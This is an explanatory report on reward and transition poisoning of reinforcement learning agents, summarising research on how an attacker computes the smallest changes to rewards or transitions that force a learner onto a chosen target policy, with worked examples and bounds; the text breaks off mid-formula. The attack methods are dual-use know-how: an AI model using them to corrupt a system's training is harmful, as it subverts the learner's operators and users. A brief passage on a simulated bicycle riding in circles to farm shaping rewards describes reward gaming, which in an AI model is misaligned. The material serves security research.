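# Reward poisoning and environment poisoning in reinforcement learning: what an attacker can force a learner to do, and the limits of such attacks

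## What is a poisoned learning environment, and what does the attacker want?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the learner, learns how to behave by trial and error. The learner takes an action, receives a number called a reward that scores the result, and gradually shifts towards actions that score well. Websites use such methods to choose which news articles and advertisements to show, and engineers use them to train robots and game-playing systems. The learner's behaviour depends on the rewards and on the situation each action leads to, so a person who can tamper with either during training can change what the learner ends up doing without changing its code.

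Security researchers call this tampering "poisoning". In reward poisoning, the attacker alters the rewards the learner observes during training. In transition poisoning, the attacker alters the probabilities of what happens after an action. Environment poisoning includes either or both.

### The learner and its environment

The standard model of such a learner's world is the Markov decision process. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner might have two states, battery charged and battery low. When charged, it can clean thoroughly, which earns a reward of 1 and leaves the battery low half the time, or clean lightly, which earns 0.5 and leaves the battery low a quarter of the time. When the battery is low, the robot can return to its dock for a reward of 0, or keep cleaning until the battery runs out and somebody has to carry it back, for a reward of −2. Either way, it begins the next step charged.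 The probabilities of moving from one state to another are called the transitions, and "Markov" means that they depend only on the present state and action.

A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every state. This robot has four possible policies. The best one is to clean thoroughly when charged and dock when low. The robot then spends two thirds of its steps charged and earns an average reward of 0.67 per step. Cleaning lightly when charged and docking when low averages 0.40, and both policies that carry on with a low battery average exactly 0.

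Average reward per step is one way to judge a learner that runs forever, the infinite-horizon case. The other is discounted reward, which multiplies a reward t steps ahead by γ^t for some discount factor γ below 1, so that sooner counts for more. The value of a state, V(s), is the discounted total that a policy collects starting from there. The action value, or Q-value, is the total for taking action a first and following the policy afterwards:

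Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ × Σ P(s, a, s′) V(s′)

Here R is the reward, P is the transition probability, and the sum runs over all possible next states s′. With γ = 0.9, the charged state has a value of about 6.90 under the robot's best policy. In that state, thorough cleaning has the same Q-value, and light cleaning has a Q-value of 6.55. Many learning algorithms estimate these Q-values and pick the action with the highest one, so a small change to the right reward can change which action they pick.

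Other tasks come in episodes. The learner plays T episodes of H steps each, and the environment resets after each one, as in a board game. The value of a state then depends on how many steps remain.

Regret is the reward a learner loses through its mistakes as it learns, compared with always following the best policy. In the average-reward case, regret after T steps is T times the best policy's average reward per step, minus the rewards the learner collected. In the episodic case, it is the sum, over T episodes, of the gap between the best policy's expected total reward and that of the policy the learner played. A no-regret learner's regret grows more slowly than T, so its average loss per step or per episode shrinks towards zero. This property is the usual mark of a good learning algorithm, but it is also very useful to the attacker.

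### Where the attacker sits

Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, place the attacker between the environment and the learner. The learner acts, the environment produces a reward, the attacker adds a number to it, and the learner updates on the sum. In their example, a chatbot greets users with a compliment and learns from the sentiment of their replies. The system decodes a friendly user's thanks as a positive reward, but a hostile user can feign anger to produce a negative one. They also cite Tay, the chatbot that Twitter users taught to make racist and misogynistic remarks shortly after its release. Tay fits the model less closely because their account does not show that the users influenced it through a reward signal.

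Transitions can be a more natural target than rewards. *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning* (Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of inventory management, where market supply and demand determine how stock levels change from one period to the next. An attacker who can shift demand can change the transitions without falsifying profit figures. A survey by Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, lists five targets: the environment, the observations, the rewards, the actions and the policy itself. This report later discusses action manipulation, where the attacker executes a different action from the one the learner chose, without the learner knowing.

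Poisoning happens during training and leaves the learner with the wrong policy, which it keeps unless it is retrained. Much of the earlier security work on reinforcement learning studied test-time attacks, which target a policy that is already trained and fixed. In these attacks, the attacker falsifies what the system perceives, for instance by changing a few pixels in a video-game frame, so that a sound policy picks the wrong action. The policy itself doesn't change, so it works as well as before once the interference stops.

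An attacker can interfere with training offline or online. In the offline form, the attacker changes the description of the environment once, and the learner then computes the best policy for the changed description without trial and error. In a similar attack, called the batch attack, the attacker edits a stored set of past experience before the learner trains on it. In the online form, the learner does not know the environment and has to explore it. At each step, the attacker sees the current state and the chosen action, and can alter the reward and next state the learner receives.

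Papers also differ in what they assume the attacker knows, and knowledge of the environment is best treated separately from knowledge of the learner. A white-box attacker knows the environment's true rewards and transitions, while a black-box attacker has to estimate them. Rakhsha and colleagues assume a white-box attacker who knows nothing of the learner's algorithm or internal parameters, only that it finds good policies. Zhang and colleagues assume a much better-informed attacker, who knows the environment, knows that the victim runs Q-learning (a standard algorithm that keeps a table of Q-values), and reads the whole table at every step. Only the outcomes of future chance events are hidden. Very few real attackers could know this much. The assumption is sensible for proving that some attack must fail, because whatever defeats the best-informed attacker also defeats the others, but it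 is less suitable for proving that an attack succeeds.

### The target policy and its price

An attacker might want the learner to take certain actions, to reach or avoid certain states, or simply to perform badly. Most of the theory studies attackers who want the learner to adopt a specific policy, called the target policy. The action this policy prescribes in a state is the target action for that state. Zhang and colleagues also allow partial targets, which accept several actions in some states and any action in others, since an attacker may care about only a few states.

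The attacker wants the target policy's score in the poisoned environment to exceed every other policy's by at least a margin ε, because a learner facing a tie may pick the other policy. *Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks* (Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues, 2020), an extended version of their work, defines the score so that it covers both average and discounted reward. To compute it, multiply the share of time the policy spends in each state by the reward it earns there, then add up the results over all states. With discounting, earlier visits count more toward that share. The paper requires every policy to visit every state with positive probability, as happens with the vacuum cleaner.

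Suppose an attacker wants the robot to learn to clean lightly and dock when its battery is low, with a margin of 0.1 in average reward per step over the policy that was previously best. The attacker can achieve this by cutting the observed reward for thorough cleaning from 1 to 0.45. The previously best policy then averages 0.30 per step, while the target policy still averages 0.40, so a robot working as designed learns the target policy and leaves the floor dirty.

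This test of success does not work in the online setting, because a learner that keeps exploring may never settle on one policy. Rakhsha and colleagues instead count deviations, the steps at which the learner does not take the target action. The attack succeeds if their number grows more slowly than the total number of steps, so that the learner takes the target action in nearly every step of a long run.

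The attacker also wants to keep the changes small. Their size is called the attack cost, and it is measured differently in the two settings. Offline, the attacker changes a fixed description, and papers commonly measure the largest single change in it. Online, the changes recur, so their sum over time is more informative. Rakhsha and colleagues argue that smaller changes are less likely to be noticed. That is plausible, but size is only a proxy for detectability here. Their formulation contains no detector, and a monitor that watches for a particular pattern might catch a small change and miss a large one. Finding the smallest change that works is an optimisation problem with a good deal of structure, and researchers with benign aims posed a version of it first.

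### Teachers, shaping and bandits

Zhang and Parkes (2008), in *Value-Based Policy Teaching with Active Indirect Elicitation*, began with the examples of teachers who hand out gold stars, parents who want a child home after school and firms that offer discounts. Each of these interested parties can reward behaviour but cannot dictate it. Zhang and Parkes modelled the person being rewarded as an agent in a Markov decision process and asked which incentives would bring about the behaviour the interested party values most. The interested party could spend only a limited total on incentives, and could add to rewards but not punish.

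Posed that way, the problem is NP-hard, meaning that nobody knows a method that solves every large instance quickly. The hard part is choosing the policy. For example, if the agent will carry any item for a payment equal to its weight, and the budget is fixed, then picking the most valuable load is the knapsack problem, which is NP-hard. Once the party has chosen a policy, the incentives are easy to compute. Zhang and Parkes (2008), in *Enabling Environment Design via Active Indirect Elicitation*, showed that a linear program, a routine kind of optimisation, finds the cheapest incentives that make the agent prefer the chosen policy to the alternatives by at least ε, a slack that plays the same role as the attacker's margin.

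The same paper notes that if rewards depend only on the state, some policies can't be made strictly optimal. Suppose there are two states and the actions "stay" and "move", and an attacker wants the agent to stay wherever it is. If one state has a higher reward, the agent in the other should move, and if the rewards are equal, it has no reason to prefer staying. If rewards depend on both state and action, an attacker with a large enough budget can induce any policy by rewarding only the prescribed actions. The attackers in the papers above work with rewards of this kind.

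Teachers usually do not know the agent's reward function, so Zhang and Parkes proposed a way to learn it. The teacher guesses the reward function, offers incentives that would work if the guess were right, watches what the agent does, and discards every reward function that the response rules out. Zhang, Parkes and Chen (2009), in *Policy Teaching Through Reward Function Learning*, gave conditions under which the number of rounds grows only logarithmically, and tested the method on a simulated advertising network. A hostile teacher using this method is an attacker who does not know the victim's rewards and learns them by probing. Rakhsha and colleagues say that poisoning is mathematically equivalent to machine teaching with an adversary as the teacher.

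In reward shaping, by contrast, an engineer adds extra rewards to speed up learning and wants the best policy to stay the same, but the extra rewards can change it. Lecture slides by Klassen (2016), *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, give the example of a bicycle that loses 1 for every step and gains 100 at a goal to the right. If each step to the right also earns a bonus of 3, a step right followed by a step back nets +1. Without discounting, repeating this forever earns more than reaching the goal. Researchers had the same problem in 1998 when they rewarded a simulated bicycle for driving towards its goal, and it rode in circles of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point.

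*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) identifies which additions to the reward leave the best policy unchanged. If each state s has a number Φ(s), called its potential, the safe addition to the reward for moving from s to s′ is γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). A step back then forfeits what the step forward gained, so circling earns nothing extra. In general, this addition lowers the Q-value of every action in a state by the same amount, Φ(s), so their ranking cannot change. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number is harmless too. The paper also proves that the condition is necessary, because any other kind of change may make the learner prefer a worse policy, unless one assumes more about the environment. An attacker therefore cannot use potential-based changes, however large, to alter the policy of a learner that finds the best one.

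The stochastic bandit, a decision process with a single state, was the first of these problems for which researchers found an online attack that needs little manipulation. The name comes from slot machines. The learner pulls one of K arms each round, and each arm gives a random reward around its own unknown average. In *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*, Jun, Li and colleagues (2018) studied what an attacker must do to make a learner pull an inferior arm almost always.

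Suppose first that the attacker knows each arm's average reward. Whenever the learner pulls a non-target arm, the attacker subtracts just enough from the reward to put that arm's average slightly below the target's. The attacker leaves the target arm's rewards unchanged. The target now has the highest average, so a learner whose regret grows like log T will pull the other arms only about log T times. The attacker changes rewards only on those pulls, so the total change also grows like log T. A better learner pulls inferior-looking arms less often, so the attacker needs to change the rewards less in total.

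Raising the target arm's reward would fool the learner just as well, but the attacker would have to do so at every pull of the target, which means nearly every round, and the total change to the rewards would grow in proportion to T. Zhang and Parkes's teacher has this problem because it is not allowed to punish the learner.

In their main result, Jun and colleagues no longer assume that the attacker knows the arms' average rewards. The attacker tracks the rewards seen so far and, after each pull of a non-target arm, lowers the reward enough to put that arm's running average below the target's, with a margin for sampling error. This works against two popular algorithms, ε-greedy and UCB, and the total change to the rewards still grows roughly logarithmically with the number of rounds. In a simulation with two arms whose averages differed by 0.1, the ε-greedy learner pulled the worse arm in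 9,994 of 10,000 rounds under attack, compared with 6 without it. These are toy experiments, and the attacker must be free to lower a reward as far as the attack requires, which isn't the case when rewards must stay in a normal range. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (2019), a follow-up, also reported an adaptive attack that forces regret proportional to the number of rounds, T, with total reward changes that grow logarithmically in T.

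The attacker can calculate the necessary cut from the gap between two average rewards only when there is one state. With several states, the attacker must also account for how each action affects later rewards. The vacuum cleaner's two ways of cleaning differ by 0.5 in immediate reward, but cutting the reward for thorough cleaning by more than 0.4 is enough to make light cleaning the better policy, because thorough cleaning also drains the battery, which lowers the robot's reward in later steps.

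## How does an attacker find the cheapest change to the rewards?

Consider an offline attacker who can change only the rewards. Rakhsha and colleagues state the task as an optimisation problem. Let R(s, a) be the true reward for taking action a in state s, R̂(s, a) the poisoned reward, and ρ(π) the score of a policy π, which here means its average reward per step in the poisoned environment. The attacker has to

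minimise ‖R̂ − R‖p

subject to ρ(target policy) ≥ ρ(π) + ε for every other policy π.

The attacker minimises the attack cost, which is found by raising the size of each reward change to the power p, adding up the results and taking the p-th root. With p = 1, this is the sum of the sizes of the changes. With p = 2, it is the straight-line distance between the two lists of rewards, and as p goes to infinity, only the largest change counts. The attacker picks p, and the choice affects which attack has the lowest cost.

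An example constructed for this report has two states, a poor one where every action gives a reward of 0 and a rich one where every action gives 1. The learner can stay or move. Each action succeeds with probability 0.9, and otherwise the other one happens. The attacker wants the learner to reach the poor state and remain there, so the target policy is to stay when poor and move when rich. A learner that follows it spends one step in ten in the rich state and earns 0.1 per step. Always moving and always staying both split the learner's time evenly between the states and earn 0.5. The best policy does the opposite of the target, moving when poor and staying when rich, and earns 0.9. The attacker wants to change the rewards so that the target policy, now the worst of the four, earns more than the other three by a margin of 0.1.

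### Checking only the neighbours

The problem as stated has one constraint for every policy other than the target. With |S| states and |A| actions, that makes |A|^|S| − 1 constraints, because a policy chooses an action separately in each state. The two-state example has 3 constraints, but an environment with 100 states and two actions has about 1.3 × 10^30, too many for any computer to list.

Rakhsha and colleagues prove that the attacker can ignore nearly all of these constraints and keep only those that compare the target policy with its neighbours, the policies that differ from it in exactly one state. If the target policy beats every neighbour by at least ε, it beats every other policy by at least ε. There are |S| × (|A| − 1) neighbours, which is 100 in the large environment and 2 in the small one.

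This is not obvious. In many optimisation problems a solution can beat everything one step away and still lose to something two steps away. It cannot happen here because of an identity that links scores to Q-values. For any two policies π and π′,

ρ(π) − ρ(π′) = Σ μ′(s) × [Q(s, π(s)) − Q(s, π′(s))]

where the sum runs over all states, μ′(s) is the share of steps that π′ spends in state s, and Q is the action value under π. (With average reward, the total reward over an endless future is infinite, so the Q-value counts each reward minus the policy's average.) If π′ is a neighbour that takes action a in state s, all the terms but one vanish:

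ρ(π) − ρ(neighbour) = μ′(s) × [Q(s, π(s)) − Q(s, a)]

So if the target policy beats a neighbour, the target action has a higher Q-value than action a in that state. If it beats all its neighbours, the target action has the highest Q-value in every state. Every term in the longer sum is then zero or positive for any rival policy, so the target policy is the best.

It remains to show that the target policy wins by at least ε against a rival that differs from it in several states. Because the target policy scores higher, the identity, this time with the rival's Q-values, implies that the rival would do better by switching to the target action in at least one of those states. That switch does not lower the rival's score. Repeating this step eventually produces a policy that differs from the target policy in a single state. This policy is a neighbour, so the target policy beats it by ε. Since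 it scores at least as much as the original rival, the target policy beats the original rival by at least ε too.

The proof assumes that every policy visits every state. If a policy never reached some state, its choice there would not affect its score. Two policies that differed only there would always tie, so no attacker could give one a margin over the other.

### Why changing only the rewards is the easy case

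The share of steps a policy spends in each state depends on the transitions, which this attacker leaves alone. The attacker can therefore compute the shares for the target policy and its neighbours in advance. Each score is then a weighted sum of rewards with known weights, and each constraint is a linear inequality in the poisoned rewards. (An attacker who changes transitions changes the shares as well, which makes the problem much harder.)

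Linear constraints and a cost of this form make the problem convex. If two sets of poisoned rewards both succeed, their average also succeeds, and its cost is no higher than the larger of their two costs. An attacker who improves an attack in small steps therefore can't get stuck on one that has a lower cost than similar attacks but not the lowest overall, and standard software finds the lowest-cost attack quickly. Rakhsha and colleagues solved the problem in about 0.01 seconds for an environment with four states and 0.83 seconds for one with 100.

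Rakhsha and colleagues also show that the reduction to neighbours works for discounted reward if discounted visits replace shares of time. In both cases the attacker needs the transition probabilities for every state and action. This is practical when the environment is small enough to write out as a table. They leave large and continuous environments to future work.

### The required penalty

The attacker could always succeed by making each alternative to the target policy less attractive, one action at a time. The amount by which the value of a non-target action a in state s must fall is the required penalty:

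χ(s, a) = [ (ρ(neighbour) − ρ(target) + ε) / μ(s) ]⁺

The scores here come from the unpoisoned environment. The neighbour is the policy that takes action a in state s and follows the target policy everywhere else, and μ(s) is the share of steps this neighbour spends in s. For target actions, χ is zero.

The numerator is the neighbour's lead over the target policy plus the margin, in reward per step. The attacker can close this gap by lowering the reward for a in s. The neighbour receives that reward only in state s, so lowering it by 1 lowers the neighbour's score by μ(s). Dividing the gap by μ(s) therefore gives the required cut. The superscript plus sign replaces negative results with zero, because the action needs no penalty if the neighbour already trails the target policy by at least the margin.

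The vacuum cleaner from the previous section illustrates both cases. A robot that cleans thoroughly averages 0.67 per step and spends two thirds of its steps charged, while light cleaning, the target, averages 0.40. The required penalty for thorough cleaning is therefore (0.67 − 0.40 + 0.10) / 0.67, or 0.55, which is how much the attacker cut the reward. Carrying on with a low battery already averages 0.40 less than docking, so it needs no penalty.

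The identity for neighbours implies that the neighbour's lead divided by μ(s) is the amount by which the Q-value of a exceeds that of the target action. The required penalty χ is therefore this excess plus ε / μ(s), or zero if the sum is negative. The ε / μ(s) term is large in states that the neighbour rarely visits. If the neighbour spends 1% of its steps in a state and ε is 0.1, the term is 10, so the attacker must impose a penalty of 10 even if the two actions were equally good to begin with. This happens because the margin is measured in average reward. A penalty in a rarely visited state has little effect on a policy's average, so it must be large to lower the average by 0.1.

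Lowering the reward of every non-target action by its required penalty always works. The target policy never takes these actions, so its score stays the same. Each neighbour takes exactly one of them, in one state, so its score ends up at least ε below the target policy's. The reward-only problem therefore has a solution for any target policy and any margin. As in the bandit attacks, the attacker must be able to lower a reward as far as necessary.

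χ is therefore also the smallest attack for an attacker who never changes the rewards of target actions. In such a non-target-only attack, each neighbour's constraint contains only one reward that the attacker can change. The attacker has to lower that reward by χ(s, a) and gains nothing by lowering it further. The solution is the same for every p, and the attacker can find it without optimisation software.

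### When raising the target's rewards saves money

In the two-state example, both neighbours earn 0.5 and spend half their steps in the state where they differ from the target policy. The required penalty is (0.5 − 0.1 + 0.1) / 0.5 = 1.0, both for moving when poor and for staying when rich. The attacker can lower both rewards by 1.0, which makes the reward −1 for moving when poor and 0 for staying when rich. An attacker who can also raise the rewards of target actions can often succeed with a smaller total change.

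Alternatively, the attacker can raise the rewards of the two target actions by 0.5 and lower those of the other two by 0.5. This halves the largest change. A different attack raises the reward for staying when poor from 0 to 0.56, lowers the reward for staying when rich from 1 to 0.44, and leaves the other two alone. All three succeed, as the average rewards per step show:

| Policy | No attack | Two rewards cut by 1.0 | All four changed by 0.5 | Two rewards changed by 0.56 |
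|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target: stay when poor, move when rich | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Always move | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Always stay | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Move when poor, stay when rich | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Largest single change | – | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.56 |
| Sum of changes | – | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.11 |

The fourth policy is not a neighbour of the target, so the attacker did not need to check it. In each case, it falls short of the target by more than the neighbours do.

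No attack on this example can keep every change below 0.5. The target policy must gain 0.5 on the policy of always staying, to cover its deficit of 0.4 plus the margin. Raising the reward for staying when poor by 1 gains only 0.4, because the target policy receives that reward in nine steps out of ten and always staying receives it in half of its steps. Raising the reward for moving when rich by 1 gains 0.1, and cutting the reward for staying when rich by 1 gains 0.5. If no change exceeds m, the total gain is at most (0.4 + 0.1 + 0.5) × m = m, so m must be at least 0.5.

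An attacker who minimises the sum of the changes would choose the last attack in the table instead. It changes only two rewards because those changes close more of the gap per unit than the others. The reward for staying when poor is the most useful one to raise, since raising it improves the target policy relative to both neighbours.

Rakhsha and colleagues found similar reductions in the required change in simulation. Their main test environment is a chain of four states with the actions "left" and "right". An action works as intended with probability 0.9, and otherwise the learner lands in a random state. Two states give a reward of 0.5 and one gives −0.5. The researchers varied the fourth state's reward between −5 and 5 and the margin between 0 and 1. The target policy was to go right everywhere. The reward attack always succeeded, but it needed larger changes as the margin grew. In many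 settings, the largest change to a single reward was much smaller when the attacker could change any reward than when it could change only those of non-target actions. A nine-state navigation task gave the same pattern. These reductions apply only offline, because an online attacker that raised the rewards of target actions would have to do so at nearly every step, as in the bandit case.

### How cheap can an attack be?

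The required penalties also give limits on the cost of the best attack without solving the optimisation problem. Rakhsha and colleagues prove that the cheapest reward change satisfies

(α/2) × ‖χ‖∞ ≤ ‖R̂ − R‖p ≤ ‖χ‖p

Here ‖χ‖∞ is the largest required penalty, and ‖χ‖p combines all the penalties the same way the attack cost combines the changes. The upper limit is the attack cost of the non-target-only attack. Since that attack always succeeds, the minimum attack cost can't be higher.

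The factor α in the lower limit measures how much the transitions overlap. The overlap between two state-action pairs is the sum, over all possible next states, of the smaller of their two probabilities of leading there. It is 1 if both pairs lead to every next state with the same probabilities, and 0 if they have no next state in common. The factor α is the smallest overlap between any two state-action pairs. In the two-state example, if one action leads to the poor and rich states with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and another with 0.1 and 0.9, their overlap is 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2.

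Overlap matters because a reward change affects more than the Q-value of its own action. It also changes the value of the state where it occurs, and so the Q-value of every action that leads there. If transitions overlap a lot, the next state depends little on the action, so changes to later rewards raise or lower all Q-values together. That does not help the attacker, who needs to raise the target action's Q-value relative to the others.

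In the proof, let c be the largest reward change, and let D be the largest resulting change in Q-value minus the smallest, with falls counted as negative. The reward changes directly contribute at most 2c to D, when one reward rises by c and another falls by c. Later steps contribute at most (1 − α)D, because any two actions share at least a fraction α of their next-state probabilities and only the rest can produce a difference. So D ≤ 2c + (1 − α)D, which rearranges to c ≥ αD/2. A successful attack has to move the Q-values of some pair of actions apart by the largest required penalty, ‖χ‖∞, so D ≥ ‖χ‖∞.

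For the two-state example, the lower limit is 0.2/2 × 1.0 = 0.1. The true minimum for the largest change is 0.5, five times the limit. The limit is loose because α comes from the pair of actions with the least overlap, whereas under the target policy the learner goes to the poor state with probability 0.9 from either state. Changes in value therefore do not build up from step to step as the proof allows. In the four-state chain, actions that aim at different states overlap by only 0.1, so the two limits on the largest change differ by a factor of 20. The limits are most useful for showing that the size of the change an attacker needs depends on the target policy's initial disadvantage and on how far a reward change can spread through the environment.

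If two actions have no next state in common, α is zero, and so is the lower limit. With discounting, a zero α no longer makes the limit zero. In the extended analysis by Rakhsha and colleagues, 1 − γ + γα replaces α in the inequality for c, and this factor is above zero for any discount factor γ below 1. A discounted learner gives less weight to distant rewards, so small changes cannot add up without limit.

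### Poisoning a stored batch of data

The lower limit extends a technique from an earlier batch attack. *Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control* (Ma, Sun and colleagues, 2019) studies a learner that receives a fixed set of records, each containing a state, the action taken, the reward and the next state. The learner estimates the transitions by counting how often each action led from each state to each next state, and estimates the rewards by averaging the recorded ones for each state and action. It then computes the best policy for the estimated environment.

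The attacker can rewrite the rewards in the records but not the states or actions. The attacker must know how the learner makes its estimates, but doesn't need to know the true environment, because the learner never sees it either and the attacker can compute the learner's estimates from the same records. This is a more realistic requirement than perfect knowledge of the transitions, at least for an insider or someone who supplies the data.

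The attacker has to choose rewards while predicting the result of the learner's own optimisation, so one optimisation problem is nested inside another. Ma and colleagues reduce this to a single convex problem in two steps. The learner's reward estimates are easy to include because they are averages, which are linear in the recorded rewards. The equation for the best policy's Q-values is harder because it contains the value of the best action in the next state, and which action is best depends on the attack. A successful attack makes the target action the best one in every state, so the researchers use the target action's value instead, which makes every constraint linear.

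They define the margin differently from Rakhsha and colleagues. The target action's Q-value must exceed that of every other action by ε in each state, regardless of how often the learner visits it. Rarely visited states therefore don't require especially large changes to the rewards.

The attack can again force any target policy by changing only the rewards. To prove this, suppose the attacker discards the original rewards and gives every target action a reward of (1 − γ)ε and every other action −γε. The target actions then all have a Q-value of ε, and the others have a Q-value of 0. This would be a clumsy attack in practice because it erases the original task.

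Let Δ be the largest amount by which a target action's Q-value falls short of another action's on the clean data, plus the margin. If the attacker minimizes the largest change to any single reward, that change will lie between ½(1 − γ)Δ and ½(1 + γ)Δ. The upper limit comes from raising the Q-values of target actions by Δ/2 and lowering all the others by Δ/2, much like changing all four rewards by 0.5 in the two-state example. With γ = 0.9, the limits are 0.05Δ and 0.95Δ, which is again a wide range. An attacker can compute Δ from the clean data and roughly estimate the required change before solving for the attack.

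If the attack is measured by the sum of its changes, the upper limit on that sum also grows in proportion to the number of records. The learner averages the rewards for each action in each state, so to shift an average by some amount, an attacker has to shift the recorded rewards by that amount on average. A larger dataset protects the learner only by giving the attacker more rewards to edit, and the average edit stays the same size.

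Ma and colleagues first tried the attack on four records from a two-state environment where staying gives a reward of 1 and moving gives 0, with γ = 0.9. The target policy was always to move, with a margin of 1. For p = 2, the smallest change that achieved this swapped the rewards, so that staying gave 0 and moving gave 1. They also added potential-based rewards to the same data, and as expected the learned policy was still to stay.

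The researchers then ran three larger tests. In one grid world, the learner originally avoided cells with a reward of −10, and the attacker wanted it to take a shorter route to the goal through two of them. In another, the learner originally went to a nearby goal worth 1, and the attacker wanted it to go to a more distant goal worth 2. The third test used 400 records of random driving with a simulated vehicle. For each task, the researchers solved the problem with p = 2, which tends to spread small changes over many rewards, and with p = 1, which tends to concentrate the changes in a few.

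| Task | Attack cost (p = 2) | Size of the original rewards (p = 2) | Rewards changed when p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid world, route through costly cells | 2.64 | 21.61 | 1 |
| Grid world, more distant goal | 0.38 | 11.09 | 12 of 124 |
| Simulated vehicle | 0.73 | 112.94 | 10 of 400 |

In the grid world where the attacker changed a single reward, the learner stays at the goal forever after it arrives and normally receives 0 there. The attacker raised the reward for one action at the goal, "go up", by 3.27. The learner could now collect this reward endlessly, and because of discounting it was worth more the sooner the learner arrived. This made it worthwhile to cross two cells at −10 each. The attacker did not change the rewards along either route, so someone who inspected only those would find nothing wrong. This attack would not work if the episode ended on arrival, because there would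 be no later reward to raise.

The vehicle test extends the method to continuous states. The state is the vehicle's position and velocity in two dimensions, and the action is a force. The learner is a linear quadratic regulator, a standard controller that assumes linear dynamics and a quadratic penalty for being away from the destination and for using force. It estimates the dynamics and the penalty from the data. The vehicle drove to (0, 0) when the learner was trained on clean data, and close to (0, 1), as the attacker intended, when it was trained on poisoned data. The attacker typically changed a reward by about 0.04, and the rewards had a typical size of 5.6.

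Ma and colleagues describe this as a dramatic change in behaviour, which seems too strong. The attack barely changed how the vehicle responded to its position and velocity. It mainly added a constant force that moved the vehicle's destination by one unit. A small change to the rewards produced a modest change in the policy, and the test does not show how large a change to the rewards a very different policy would require.

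This attacker can't choose just any target policy, either. The controller can learn only policies that are best for some quadratic penalty, so the attacker has to pick such a penalty and compute the policy it produces. In the grid worlds, the learner estimates a separate reward for every action in every state, and the attacker can adjust each one independently. When a learner fits one formula to all its rewards, the attacker has fewer numbers to adjust and can't force some target policies, however much it changes the data.

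## What can be forced by changing where actions lead?

An attacker who cannot change the rewards can still make an action less attractive by changing where it leads. An action's Q-value includes the value of the states that follow, so it falls when the action leads to good states less often. If the attacker moves transition probability m from a next state with value V₁ to one with value V₂, the action's Q-value falls by γm(V₁ − V₂), with γ = 1 when the learner maximises average reward.

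Suppose the attacker again wants the robot vacuum cleaner to clean lightly, and gives it a worn battery that thorough cleaning always drains, instead of draining it half the time. The robot then alternates between cleaning thoroughly for a reward of 1 and docking for 0, which averages 0.50 per step and still beats the 0.40 for light cleaning. Thorough cleaning can't lead anywhere worse than a low battery, so the attacker also has to interfere with docking, which is part of the target policy. If the dock charges the battery only one time in four, light cleaning averages 0.25 and thorough cleaning 0.20, because recharging now takes four steps on average. The robot learns to clean lightly, but the target policy now earns much less than before the attack.

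### How large a margin can the attacker reach?

A reward attacker can force any target policy with any margin, but a transition attacker can only change how often the learner collects existing rewards. Every policy's average reward lies between the lowest and highest rewards, so the margin cannot exceed the difference between them. Rakhsha and colleagues note that a transition attack may be impossible when the rewards are constant or nearly constant.

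Much also depends on which transitions the attacker may change, as the two-state example from the previous section shows. The rich state gives a reward of 1, the poor state gives 0, and the target policy of staying when poor and moving when rich averages 0.1 per step. Suppose first that the attacker may change only the transitions of non-target actions. Under the target policy, both states lead to the poor state with probability 0.9, so the value of the rich state is exactly 1 higher than that of the poor state. Before the attack, staying when rich has a Q-value 0.8 above that of the target action. The attacker can at most make staying lead to the poor state every time, which shifts 0.9 of its probability and lowers its Q-value by 0.9, leaving it 0.1 below that of the target action.

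That lead nearly disappears when measured in average reward. A learner that always stays still reaches the rich state by accident about once every 11 steps, so it earns about 0.091 per step. The target policy beats it by only 0.009, while the reward attacks achieved a margin of 0.1.

An attacker who can also change where the target actions lead can do much better. Swapping the effects of "stay" and "move" in both states makes the target policy earn 0.9, while both neighbours still earn 0.5. A smaller change, shifting half of every action's probability, is enough for a margin of 0.1. Target actions then lead to the rich state with probability 0.6, and the other actions with probability 0.4.

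| Policy | No attack | Non-target actions always lead to the poor state | Every action shifted by 0.5 | Effects of the actions swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target: stay when poor, move when rich | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Always move | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Always stay | 0.5 | 0.091 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Move when poor, stay when rich | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Margin of the target policy | – | 0.009 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
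| Largest change to one action's probabilities | – | 1.8 | 1.0 | 1.6 |

The last row gives the sum of the absolute changes to an action's next-state probabilities, the measure Rakhsha and colleagues use for transition changes. Moving half of the probability counts as 1.0, because the attacker takes 0.5 from one state and adds 0.5 to another. The attack on non-target actions makes the largest change to a single action and achieves the smallest margin.

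### What the attacker has to leave in place

Rakhsha and colleagues add one more constraint to the attacker's problem. If P(s, a, s′) is the original probability of reaching s′ and P̂(s, a, s′) the poisoned one, the attacker must keep

P̂(s, a, s′) ≥ δ × P(s, a, s′)

for a chosen δ above 0 and no greater than 1. The attacker can make a transition rarer, down to a fraction δ of its original probability, but cannot eliminate it. (New transitions are allowed.) Every state that a policy could reach before the attack therefore stays reachable.

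This constraint preserves the assumption that every policy visits every state. If staying when poor never led to the rich state, for example, the target policy would tie with the policy of always staying. The constraint also means the attacker can approach the margin of 0.009 in the example but never reach it.

In their simulations, the researchers set δ to 0.0001, which barely restricts the attacker. But a small δ can be a practical disadvantage for the attacker, because the poisoned environment may take so long to move between some states that a policy's average over a realistic run is far from its long-run score. If the learner has to explore, long travel times can also increase its regret and therefore the number of steps it takes to settle on the target policy. The researchers suggest adjusting δ to the length of the run, but leave the details to future work.

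### A condition that guarantees success

The 2020 paper gives a condition under which a transition attack exists. The attack behind it is simple. The attacker picks the state with the lowest value under the target policy, calls it the sink, and makes troublesome non-target actions lead there more often. It succeeds if every non-target action a in every state s either needs no penalty or satisfies

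R(s, target action) − R(s, a) + B(s) − V_min − δ(V_max − V_min) ≥ ε(1 + D).

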